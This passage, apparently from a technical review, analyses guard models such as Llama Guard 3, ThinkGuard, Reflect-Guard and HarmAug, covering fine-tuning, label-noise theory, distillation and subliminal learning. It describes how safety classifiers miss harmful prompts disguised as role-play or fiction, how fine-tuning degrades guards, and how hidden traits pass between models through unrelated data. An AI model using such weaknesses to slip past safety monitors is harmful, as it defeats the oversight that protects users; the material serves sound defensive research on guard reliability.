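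Llama Guard 3 benefited much less from new instructions than gpt-oss-safeguard did. With the risk list in its input, it still missed almost half of the unsafe prompts. The comparison is not quite fair, since gpt-oss-safeguard got a much more detailed policy with worked examples. Still, it suggests that Llama Guard 3 had two separate problems for this purpose. Its own policy didn't cover the risks, and it often failed to apply a policy that did. Fine-tuning fixed both on this test, but a descendant could be said to inherit only the second as a defect.

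Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same recall, but the share of unsafe prompts that both miss could be anywhere from 29% to 64%.

### Training with explanations

Two other projects tried to improve Llama Guard 3 on harms that its policy already at least partly covers. Both trained it to write an explanation along with its verdict, on the theory that guards miss harmful content because they rely on surface features. Both also trained a control version on the same examples with only the labels, and the labels account for most of the improvement in each project.

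For *THINKGUARD* (2025), Wen, Zhou and colleagues used up to 15,000 examples from BeaverTails, the public dataset Meta had earlier used to fine-tune Llama Guard 2. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model received each conversation with its human label and wrote a critique justifying the label. The researchers then updated all of Llama Guard 3's weights, not just an adapter, over four passes through the data. The resulting guard gives its verdict before its critique, so users who only want the verdict can stop it early.

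| Benchmark | F1: Llama Guard 3 | F1: labels only | F1: ThinkGuard | AUPRC: Llama Guard 3 | AUPRC: labels only | AUPRC: ThinkGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.645 | 0.837 | 0.823 | 0.879 | 0.910 | 0.912 |
| ToxicChat | 0.434 | 0.560 | 0.635 | 0.556 | 0.591 | 0.653 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.754 | 0.802 | 0.809 | 0.795 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.805 |
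| Average | 0.644 | 0.723 | 0.748 | 0.751 | 0.768 | 0.791 |

Labels alone account for about three quarters of the gain in average F1, but over half of that comes from BeaverTails, where F1 rises by 0.192 and AUPRC by only 0.031. As with Aegis, much of the change may come from a shift in the threshold. The scoring also favors models trained on BeaverTails, since for most guards Wen and colleagues counted an unsafe verdict as correct only if it included the right harm category. A model can therefore score higher there by learning BeaverTails' category names.

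The critiques seem to help mainly on datasets the model wasn't fine-tuned on. ThinkGuard's AUPRC is 0.06 higher than the label-only version's on ToxicChat and 0.04 higher on WildGuardMix, so it ranks prompts better and doesn't just flag more of them. On OpenAI Moderation, both fine-tuned versions have a slightly lower F1 than Llama Guard 3. Wen and colleagues also tried putting a few labeled examples in Llama Guard 3's input instead of training it, which lowered its average F1 to 0.628.

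### Disguised requests

*Reflect-Guard* (Lin, You and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower weakness in Llama Guard 3, which misses nearly half of the harmful prompts that hide their purpose behind role-play, fiction or a professional pretext. The training set had 500 prompts from WildGuardMix and 500 from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short analysis of each prompt, and the researchers trained a rank-16 adapter to produce the analysis before the verdict. They used QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing the frozen weights to four bits each. Training took about an hour, with three passes through the data.

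Their main test set, the test portion of WildGuardMix, has 754 harmful and 945 harmless prompts. They also used JailbreakBench, which has 282 attack prompts. In the table, the shares of harmless prompts flagged are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Version | Recall | Recall on disguised prompts | F1 | Harmless prompts flagged | JailbreakBench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
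| Llama Guard 3 | 0.663 | 0.513 | 0.770 | 5% | 89.7% |
| Fine-tuned on labels only | 0.853 | 0.845 | 0.860 | 10% | 100% |
| Reflect-Guard | 0.863 | 0.921 | 0.842 | 15% | 98.2% |

The label-only control has the best F1. Compared with it, Reflect-Guard catches about 8 more harmful prompts but wrongly flags about 44 more harmless ones. Asking the original Llama Guard 3 for an analysis, without further training, did not help, and its F1 was 0.761. Reflect-Guard catches more disguised prompts than the control but fewer undisguised ones. No single change of threshold would produce that pattern, so the written analyses do have a specific effect. These results come from one training run per version, and Lin and colleagues estimate that F1 could vary by one or two points between runs.

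However, recall and false alarms were both higher in the label-only version than in its parent. Lowering the threshold would have the same effect, and training on data that was 77% harmful could have made the model more likely to flag content. Without AUPRC, one can't tell how much of the improvement came from better separating harmful content from safe content.

Lin and colleagues also provide something rare, a count of misses on the same items. Seventy-eight harmful prompts got past all three versions, and another 29 got past the parent and the label-only version but not Reflect-Guard. The parent and the label-only version therefore share 107 misses, while the label-only version's recall implies about 111 misses in total. Nearly everything it misses, its parent missed too. If the two sets of misses were independent, only about 40 would overlap. (The counts are approximate. The parent's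 recall implies 254 misses, but the paper's error analysis gives 291.)

Fine-tuning on labels removed many of the parent's misses and added almost no new ones, though it roughly doubled the false alarms. The parent and its descendant clearly fail on the same items, but this result doesn't establish why. Some of the 107 prompts may be hard for every guard or have debatable labels, and Lin and colleagues didn't test an unrelated guard on them. The same pattern would also appear if the descendant simply flagged more prompts than its parent.

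### What a repair can cost

Fine-tuning a guard to catch more harmful prompts may also make it flag more harmless ones. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3Guard on harmful requests worded indirectly, directly and bluntly. Its recall on the harmful requests that the protected chatbot would answer rose from 0.24 to 0.98, but it also flagged more harmless text. Adding harmless requests with the same range of wordings to the training data removed the false alarms on indirect phrasing.

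Fine-tuning can damage a guard even when the data contain nothing harmful. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guards on ordinary instructions and answers, to imitate a company adapting a guard to its own field. They gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for refusal words. The refusal rate fell from 85% to zero for IBM's Granite Guardian and from 35% to 5% for WildGuard, but rose from 5% to 15% for Llama Guard 3.

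These refusal rates are hard to interpret. Llama Guard 3 is meant to output "unsafe" rather than refuse, and 90% of its outputs already counted as ambiguous before the extra training. After training, all of Granite Guardian's outputs were ambiguous, and the measured distance between harmful and harmless prompts inside the model was exactly zero. Training may have broken Granite Guardian altogether, rather than leaving a working guard that misjudges harm.

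A larger test of WildGuard is more convincing. On four benchmarks of harmful prompts, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. The only evidence of damage to Llama Guard 3 itself comes from its activations, where a measure of how clearly they separate harmful from harmless prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Hossain and colleagues limited the damage by penalizing changes to the internal directions that separate the two kinds of prompt. With this penalty, the share of successful attacks on WildGuard fell to 3.6%, below the original 9.2%.

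Fan and colleagues' general training data was also meant to preserve the guard's old abilities while it learned a new one. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes avoiding this conflict by training a separate specialist model for each new threat and leaving the existing ones frozen. A router sends each input to a specialist. The old specialists keep their abilities, but developers still have to update the router for every new threat, and a harmful prompt sent to the wrong specialist could go undetected.

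### Gaps that nobody has described

These repairs worked when the builders could describe the gap and supply labeled examples of it, and worked best when they could also supply harmless examples that closely resembled the harmful ones. If the training examples omit a kind of prompt, fine-tuning changes the model's verdicts on it only as a side effect.

Fan and colleagues learned about risks to older users from incident reports, forum posts and interviews. Llama Guard 3's scores on the usual benchmarks were unlikely to reveal these risks because those benchmarks focus on general harms. If builders don't know about a gap, they won't add training or test examples for it, so a descendant model's scores can improve while the gap remains.

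Training sometimes closes a gap it did not target. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) trained a guard on WildGuardMix with four of the sixteen risk topics, chosen at random, left out, and reports that the guard still recognized harmful prompts on those topics. The Aegis guards likewise got much better at flagging requests for help with cyberattacks, which their training data barely covered. But topics from a standard list of harms probably share many features, such as openly malicious requests. A question about a ladder has none of these features, and guards with broad safety training mostly let it through.

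Reflect-Guard, its parent and the label-only control all missed the same 78 harmful prompts, which shows that a gap can remain even on a familiar subject. Many of these prompts concern private information, such as "How can I see who my partner texts?", or phrase a stereotype as a neutral question about demographics. Lin and colleagues attribute the misses to a lack of training examples. They can now add some, but only because the human labels in WildGuardMix revealed the errors.

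In sample outputs printed by Wen and colleagues, the first Llama Guard gave a verdict of "safe" and then produced a headline about the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi. An Aegis guard produced the same headline after its verdict on a different conversation. The text doesn't affect the verdicts and may come from Llama 2, whose weights both guards contain. Training the Aegis guard on NVIDIA's 11,000 examples evidently didn't remove this quirk.

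## Why some label errors are learned and others cancel out

When one guard model learns from another's verdicts, the number of mistakes the student makes depends on how the teacher's mistakes are distributed, not just on their number. A student with enough data can become more accurate than its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are scattered at random, but it usually learns to repeat mistakes that are concentrated on a recognizable kind of prompt.

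### Random flips

Let η(x) be the true probability that a prompt x is harmful. An ideal guard with a threshold of 0.5 flags every prompt for which η(x) is above that threshold.

Now suppose that every training label has the same probability ρ of being wrong. A prompt can get the label "unsafe" in two ways. Either it is harmful and the label is right, which has probability (1 − ρ)η(x), or it is harmless and the label is wrong, which has probability ρ(1 − η(x)). The student therefore sees "unsafe" with probability

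(1 − ρ)η(x) + ρ(1 − η(x)) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η(x)

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and 0.1 becomes 0.26, but 0.5 stays at 0.5. As long as the error rate ρ is below one half, the noise pulls every probability toward 0.5 without moving any across it. An ideal student, with unlimited data and the capacity to learn these probabilities exactly, would flag the same prompts as if all its labels had been correct, but with less confidence.

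The guarantee covers only a threshold of one half. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that any other threshold must shift by an amount that depends on the noise. Suppose a developer wants to flag everything with a true probability above 0.25. No single threshold on the student's score is right for every topic, because the matching threshold is 0.30 on a topic where 10% of the labels are wrong and 0.45 on one where 40% are wrong.

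### More misses than false alarms

Guards rarely make both kinds of error equally often. Let m be the share of harmful prompts that the teacher misses and f the share of harmless prompts that it flags. The general formula that Menon and colleagues derive then becomes

f + (1 − m − f)η(x)

The probability that a prompt is labeled "unsafe" crosses one half where η(x) = (0.5 − f) / (1 − m − f), which is usually not 0.5. Here η(x) is the probability that the prompt is harmful, m is the share of harmful prompts the labeler misses, and f is the share of harmless prompts it flags. In the calibration tests described earlier, Llama Guard missed 39.9% of the harmful Aegis prompts and flagged 3.2% of the harmless ones. If those errors fell at random within each class, the student would flag only prompts with more than an 82% probability of being harmful, instead of 50%. On WildGuardMix, Llama Guard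 missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts. Under the same assumption, even a prompt that is certainly harmful would have only a 39% chance of being labeled "unsafe", so an ideal student with a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing.

The student's ranking of prompts is still correct, because the formula rises with η(x) whenever m and f sum to less than 1. Its AUPRC would not fall, and lowering the threshold to 0.32 for the Aegis prompts or 0.21 for WildGuardMix would restore the right boundary. Developers can also correct for the imbalance during training. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) shows how to adjust the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, if the two error rates are known. To find those rates, a developer needs some labels that don't come from the teacher.

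### Errors concentrated on one kind of prompt

Both calculations assume that the teacher is equally likely to miss any harmful prompt, but in reality the miss rate m depends on the prompt. If a prompt x is certainly harmful, the teacher labels it "unsafe" with probability 1 − m(x). An ideal student therefore flags x if the teacher catches more than half of such prompts, and otherwise misses it.

A guard with a fixed threshold normally gives the same verdict each time it classifies the same text, but its errors are still effectively random for a student model that can't detect any feature distinguishing the prompts the guard missed from those it caught. The same errors could therefore be random for one student and systematic for another.

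In a hypothetical example, a teacher labels 5,000 harmful prompts and misses 1,000 of them, so its recall is 80%. It labels all harmless prompts correctly. Its misses are all within one kind of prompt, such as requests disguised as role-play, and are scattered evenly within that kind. The table shows what an ideal student learns, depending on how many of the 5,000 prompts are of that kind.

| Harmful prompts of that kind | Share the teacher misses | Teacher's recall | Student's recall | Joint misses |
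|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (all of them) | 20% | 80% | 100% | 0 |
| 2,500 | 40% | 80% | 100% | 0 |
| 1,600 | 62.5% | 80% | 68% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 80% | 80% | 1,000 |

If the teacher's misses are scattered over all harmful prompts, the student flags all 5,000. If they make up one whole kind of prompt, the student misses exactly what the teacher misses. If the teacher misses most but not all of one kind, the student can do worse than the teacher. For example, when the teacher catches only 600 of 1,600 role-play prompts, the student treats those 600 correct labels as noise and misses all 1,600. The teacher's recall is 80% in every row, so a developer can't use it to predict which of these results the student will have.

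Training a student on the teacher's probabilities instead of its verdicts can preserve useful information. Suppose the teacher gives every harmful role-play prompt a score of 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels them all "safe", and a student trained on those labels learns to score them near zero. A student trained on the scores learns 0.40, and a developer could later catch these prompts by lowering the threshold to 0.35. If the teacher had scored them at 0.02, the same as thousands of harmless prompts, the probabilities would not help.

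Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, conclude that a cleverer training method can't detect systematic errors without another source of labels, unless one makes strong assumptions about the data. Suppose a teacher labels every question about reading a partner's messages "safe". The training data would be the same whether the policy allows such questions or the teacher is wrong about all of them. A student can only depart from its teacher here if it has information from somewhere else, such as human labels or the general knowledge in its base model.

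### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested the effect of random label errors on a guard model. Na trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters, on 127,465 conversations from the GuardReasoner training data, then repeated the training with some of the labels randomly flipped. The scores are F1 in percentage points, averaged over three tasks: recognizing harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals. The comparison model is a smaller classifier based on Google's T5.

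| Labels flipped | LeanGuard | T5 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost about 0.81 points for every 10% of labels flipped, and the T5 classifier lost 1.55. The LeanGuard figures come from a single random seed, but LeanGuard's total loss of 2.5 points is much larger than the 0.26-point variation Na found between seeds with clean labels.

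Na overstates the result by calling it robustness to realistic label noise. The flips were symmetric and independent of the content, and an ideal student ignores such noise completely. The experiment shows that a real student with limited data does not fall far short of that ideal, but it did not test systematic errors. A teacher that labels all requests for malware "safe" might get far fewer than 30% of its labels wrong, yet its student could miss all such requests.

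The best direct comparison of the two kinds of error comes from outside the guard literature. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained simple linear classifiers on science questions, using a list of features that a language model had computed for each question. The teachers used only the first part of the list and the students used all of it, so a student could reproduce its teacher's errors perfectly. These students were hardly more accurate than their teachers. The researchers then replaced the teachers' labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to match the teachers' accuracy. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

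A third version added random flips to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The students were about as accurate as that teacher was without the added flips. As the theory predicts, they learned the teacher's systematic errors but not the random ones.

Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned full language models on sets of labels with the same error rate but different error patterns. One set had errors on random items, and another had them on the longest prompts. The students' accuracy varied widely between patterns. When the longest prompts were mislabeled, students began to copy the errors much sooner than when the errors came from an ordinary weaker model. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

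### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns and colleagues got more encouraging results in their main experiments, where they trained small models on correct labels, had them label new data, and fine-tuned much larger models on those labels. The larger models usually became more accurate than the small ones, even though the small models' errors were not random. The researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. They think the larger model had already learned a lot about the task in its earlier training, and the labels mainly indicate which question to answer.

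They measured the effect as the share of a performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 70%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half. When the task was to predict which of several chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. That task is probably closer to a guard's work than most of the language tasks, since it also requires judging what an assistant should say.

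Students still copied some of their teachers' errors. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have repeated some mistakes. In the preference task, students with much weaker teachers often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar sequence in a mathematical model of simple image classifiers. With plentiful data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but continued training can undo the gain.

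Larger students copied fewer of the errors, which surprised Burns and colleagues because a larger model has more capacity to copy them. Guard developers usually train a small student from a larger teacher instead, as with the phone-sized Llama Guard, HarmAug and the CPU classifiers, so it would be risky to expect the same self-correction. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) cites five earlier studies in which distillation from a strong teacher to a weaker student reduced accuracy on minority groups in the data, which for a guard could be unusual kinds of harmful prompts.

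In their own work, they study when a stronger student escapes a systematic error that its teacher makes by learning a misleading shortcut, such as recognizing cows by the pasture behind them. In their mathematical model, a student with enough teacher-labeled data always outperforms its teacher if unusual cases are equally common in the teacher's training data and the data the teacher labels. If the shares differ, the student may not improve on its teacher however much data it gets. A guard developer could plausibly create this problem by using a teacher trained on plainly worded requests to label a collection full of jailbreaks. Experiments on image datasets agreed with the theory, and retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident helped.

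Other theoretical work suggests that close agreement with the teacher can be a bad sign. A student that reproduces every verdict has corrected none of the teacher's errors. For models that predict a number, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount that the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels. The proof relies on assumptions about the student, and disagreement is no advantage if the teacher was right.

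The student also needs information that the teacher lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. Students gained more on tasks where their answers differed more from the teacher's before training. Two guards built from similar Llama models and trained on overlapping data might therefore gain little from each other's labels, though the study did not include guard models.

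Burns and colleagues encouraged disagreement by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students copied fewer of the teacher's errors. The method depends on the student's own predictions being good. If the base model also classifies a disguised request as harmless, more confidence will strengthen the mistake.

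None of these experiments used one guard to train another. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) comes somewhat closer, with tests on data about which replies are less harmful, but its models were general-purpose ones such as GPT-2. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* describes a guard with one part that learned from GPT-4o-mini's labels to highlight the words that make a prompt unsafe. The paper reports that GPT-4o-mini's performance did not set an upper limit on the guard's. That result is about highlighting words, and the guard's separate safe or unsafe verdict could behave differently.

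### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Research on subliminal learning gives some reason to doubt the assumption, made so far, that a student can learn only errors that appear in its labels. If that assumption held, a teacher's mistakes about self-harm could not reach a student whose training prompts never concerned self-harm.

Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student answers "cat" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

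Cloud and colleagues found this only when teacher and student came from the same base model, and they offered a mathematical explanation. The teacher starts from the same weights as the student, and a change to those weights affects its animal preferences and, very slightly, the numbers it generates. Training the student to imitate those numbers pushes its weights in a similar direction, which can also alter its animal preferences.

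If guards behave like this, a student might acquire its teacher's blind spot about self-harm from verdicts on fraud and weapons, even if every self-harm prompt were removed from the training data. Whether this happens depends heavily on conditions that the follow-up studies disagree about.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether a student must share its teacher's base model to pick up the teacher's preferences. They trained many students on number sequences and counted the runs in which the student came to favor the teacher's favorite animal more than any control student did. With the same base model, this happened in 97% of runs, and the typical increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and training data order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical increase of 0.8 points.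 A shared base was therefore not necessary, but it made the effect far stronger in this setting. It gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every possible next word. Most of these experiments used a model with only 160 million parameters.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments it depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. Tang and colleagues dispute the latter limit, since they did observe transfer after training all the weights. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% with an empty one, compared with 9% before training. This dependence offers little reassurance about guards, because a guard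 usually gets the same instructions in training and in use.

A guard's verdict carries much less information than a list of numbers. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) studied training labels that are more like such verdicts. A neutral student wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and a judge with a preference for one animal picked the best and the worst. The student then learned from these choices alone. The student and judge were both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. Training on the judge's choices raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 points relative to a control, and reversing the choices lowered it by 7.9. The effect was weakest for pandas. The experiment also artificially strengthened the signal, because the judge ranked each sequence by how much more likely it became when the judge was told to love the animal. A real guard's verdicts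 mostly reflect the content of the prompt, which would obscure much of any hidden signal.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed that advantage and used the judge's whole score as the student's reward. They compared pairs of students whose judges preferred different animals, in 48 combinations of model, animals and type of text. Seventeen combinations showed clear but small transfer. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

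It isn't clear how much of this applies to the Llama Guard line. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, the family from which Meta built Llama Guard 3, but Kim and Choi found it in the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. None of the subliminal learning studies described here tested a guard model. A guard trained from Llama 3.1 8B on Llama Guard 3's verdicts would be the most exposed to subliminal learning, because the two would share a base model.

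A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether verdicts transmit hidden traits. A developer could remove one topic from the training prompts, have Llama Guard 3 label the rest, and train two students on those labels, one from Llama 3.1 8B and one from an unrelated model. If verdicts do transmit hidden traits, the Llama student should miss more of the removed-topic prompts that Llama Guard 3 misses than the other student does. The developer would have to repeat the comparison with labels from an unrelated guard, since two models built from Llama 3.1 might miss the same prompts even if neither was trained on the other's labels.

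## Students trained on Llama Guard verdicts mixed with other labels

HarmAug, a small guard model that Lee and colleagues built in 2024, was trained partly on Llama Guard 3's verdicts and partly on labels from other sources. On ToxicChat, where Llama Guard 3 is weakest, the student clearly outperforms its teacher. The outside labels are the most likely reason, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. Meta used a similar mixture for Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, a guard model small enough to run on phones, except that both sets of labels came from the Llama Guard line.

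### HarmAug's two sources of labels

Lee and colleagues wanted a guard small enough for a phone. Their student is DeBERTa-v3-large, a Microsoft language model with 435 million parameters, about 5% as many as its teacher has. DeBERTa reads a whole text at once and outputs a score instead of writing an answer. It shares no weights with Llama, so it could pick up Llama Guard 3's errors only from the training data.

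Part of that data is the training portion of WildGuardMix, whose examples already had harm labels. The rest starts from 100,000 instructions written by Gemma 1.1, a small Google model. Lee and colleagues used each instruction three times, once with a refusal, once with a harmful reply and once with no reply, which makes 300,000 items. Llama Guard 3 labeled an item "unsafe" if it scored the item above 0.5.

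The student minimizes a loss with two terms:

loss = (1 − λ) × KL(teacher, student) + λ × CE(label, student)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the student gives the same probabilities as the teacher, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. CE, the cross-entropy, is small when the student gives a high probability to the label in the dataset. Lee and colleagues set λ, which balances the two terms, to 0.5, so matching the teacher and matching the labels count equally.

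They got the best results with hard labels, which means that the student learned from the teacher's verdicts and not from its probabilities. Take a WildGuardMix prompt that has the label "unsafe" but that Llama Guard 3 calls "safe". If q is the student's probability of "unsafe", the loss on this prompt is

−½ log(1 − q) − ½ log q

This is lowest at q = 0.5, which is the threshold. There, the two sources cancel out, and the student's verdict depends on what it learns from similar prompts.

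For a group of similar prompts, an ideal student's score is λa + (1 − λ)r, where a is the share that the dataset labels "unsafe" and r is the share that the teacher flags. Suppose 95% of the disguised requests in WildGuardMix are labeled "unsafe", but Llama Guard 3 flags only 30% of them. With λ = 0.5, the student's score would be 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.625, so it would flag these requests. If it were trained on the teacher's verdicts alone, its score would be 0.30 and it would miss them.

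The synthetic items have no outside label, so both terms of the loss use Llama Guard 3's verdict. λ makes no difference for them, and the teacher has more influence overall than a λ of 0.5 suggests. If the training data contained three synthetic disguised requests for every one from WildGuardMix, the ideal score in this example would drop to 0.38, and the student would miss these requests after all.

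Lee and colleagues tried several degrees of smoothing on the teacher's probabilities, and hard labels gave the highest average AUPRC. This is a little surprising, because a teacher's probabilities can show which of its wrong verdicts were close calls. Perhaps a student that imitated Llama Guard 3's scores closely learned a poor ranking, since Llama Guard 3's AUPRC on ToxicChat is only 0.482.

### Scores of the teacher and the student

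The table compares Llama Guard 3 with the finished student and with a version trained without the synthetic items. That version still learned from the teacher's verdicts on WildGuardMix. The student scores are averages of three training runs.

| Test set | F1: teacher | F1: student | F1: no synthetic items | AUPRC: teacher | AUPRC: student | AUPRC: no synthetic items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
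| ToxicChat | 0.486 | 0.628 | 0.612 | 0.482 | 0.755 | 0.684 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.685 | 0.758 | 0.751 | 0.813 | 0.827 | 0.834 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.806 | 0.724 | 0.709 | 0.887 | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| HarmBench | 0.855 | 0.833 | 0.838 | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.881 |
| Average | 0.708 | 0.736 | 0.727 | 0.772 | 0.836 | 0.796 |

The student has a higher F1 than the teacher on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, and a lower F1 on OpenAI Moderation and HarmBench. Its lead on WildGuardMix is unsurprising because it trained on other examples from the same collection. On OpenAI Moderation, its F1 is 0.08 lower but its AUPRC is almost the same, so a different threshold would probably recover much of the loss.

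The paper's appendix gives slightly different scores for the teacher, with an F1 of 0.700 on WildGuardMix, 0.788 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.845 on HarmBench. None of these would change which model has the higher F1. The paper also claims that the student's AUPRC is higher than the teacher's on OpenAI Moderation, which is true if the teacher's AUPRC is 0.875, as in the appendix, but false if it is 0.887, as in the main results.

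On ToxicChat, AUPRC rises by 0.27, so a shift in the threshold can't explain the improvement. Most of the gain is in recall. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 3, the teacher, caught 48.9% of the harmful prompts and the HarmAug student caught 81.4%, at nearly the same precision. The teacher missed 51.1% and the student 18.6%, so the student must have caught at least about 64% of the harmful prompts that the teacher missed. The student also flagged more harmless prompts, 7.2% against the teacher's 4.4%.

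So the student did not copy most of Llama Guard 3's misses on this test. Some of those misses may not have been mistakes under Meta's policy, since ToxicChat defines harm differently. The student may have learned a broader definition of harm from WildGuardMix rather than learned to correct its teacher's errors.

### What could explain the improvement

The student differs from its teacher in labels, architecture and training data. Lee and colleagues varied some of these separately.

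The synthetic items explain little of the gain in F1. Without them, the student scored 0.612 on ToxicChat, almost 90% of the way from the teacher's score to the finished student's. But they did improve the ranking, raising AUPRC from 0.684 to 0.755 on ToxicChat and from 0.787 to 0.879 on OpenAI Moderation. Some of this improvement may not come from Llama Guard 3's knowledge. In another version, Lee and colleagues swapped, inserted and deleted words in the existing WildGuardMix examples, without adding new instructions. AUPRC on OpenAI Moderation then reached 0.839, more than half of the gain achieved with the synthetic items.

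DeBERTa's architecture can't be the whole explanation either. Lee and colleagues trained eight other students, with 71 to 494 million parameters, on the same data. On ToxicChat, seven of them beat the teacher's F1 and all eight beat its AUPRC. The size of the gain does depend on the model, though. Qwen2-Instruct, the largest of the eight and the only one that generates text as Llama does, had the lowest AUPRC, at 0.552.

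That leaves the WildGuardMix labels, which all of these students learned from. The scores of WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard fine-tuned on WildGuardMix, give some indirect support. Its F1 is 0.655 on ToxicChat, 0.750 on WildGuardMix, 0.727 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.860 on HarmBench. On average, the HarmAug student's F1 differs from WildGuard's by 0.016 and from that of its Llama Guard teacher by 0.080, so the student seems to resemble WildGuard more closely. However, guards with matching F1 scores can still rank examples differently, and Lee and colleagues could not compute AUPRC for WildGuard.

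A direct test would vary λ, which Lee and colleagues kept at 0.5. A student trained on WildGuardMix alone would learn only from the dataset's labels at λ = 1 and only from the teacher's verdicts at λ = 0. If the dataset's labels improved the student's performance, its ToxicChat score should fall steadily as λ approaches zero, and it should repeat a larger share of the teacher's misses.

The advantage disappeared on ToxicChat when Lee and colleagues removed the 100,000 synthetic prompts without replies and kept the other 200,000 synthetic items. F1 dropped to about 0.49, no better than the teacher's and far below the 0.612 of the version trained with no synthetic items. The format of the data is a more likely cause than the teacher's labels, because ToxicChat contains only prompts, and a student that mostly sees prompts with replies may learn to judge the reply. F1 on OpenAI Moderation, another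 prompt-only test, rose from 0.724 to 0.763. Both changes could occur if the student had become more reluctant to flag prompts without replies.

### Copied mistakes in better students

The weak-to-strong experiments showed that a student can beat its teacher on average and still copy some of its mistakes. HarmAug did not compare students trained on the true labels alone with students that also had a teacher. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) did so in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, although with classifiers for particle physics. They trained five small models both ways to recognize jets of particles from top quarks. When a model had a teacher, the loss gave a weight of 0.7 to imitating the teacher and 0.3 to matching the true labels.

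All five students of the weakest teacher, a model called ParT, outperformed it. Two of them were already better than ParT when trained without it, and training with it improved them further. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the true labels and to the teacher's probabilities, which help keep a student from becoming overconfident. But the students also reproduced mistakes that only their own teacher made. HarmAug's average scores would not show whether it had inherited a few such mistakes from Llama Guard 3, and its high recall on ToxicChat only limits how many of Llama Guard 3's misses it can share.

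The amount of copying seems to depend on the weight given to the teacher. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained students on images, audio and text with teacher weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. As controls, they trained some models without a teacher and others with a fake teacher that gave every answer the same probability. The students with the fake teacher were often the most accurate, so an improvement after distillation doesn't prove that a student learned anything specific from its teacher.

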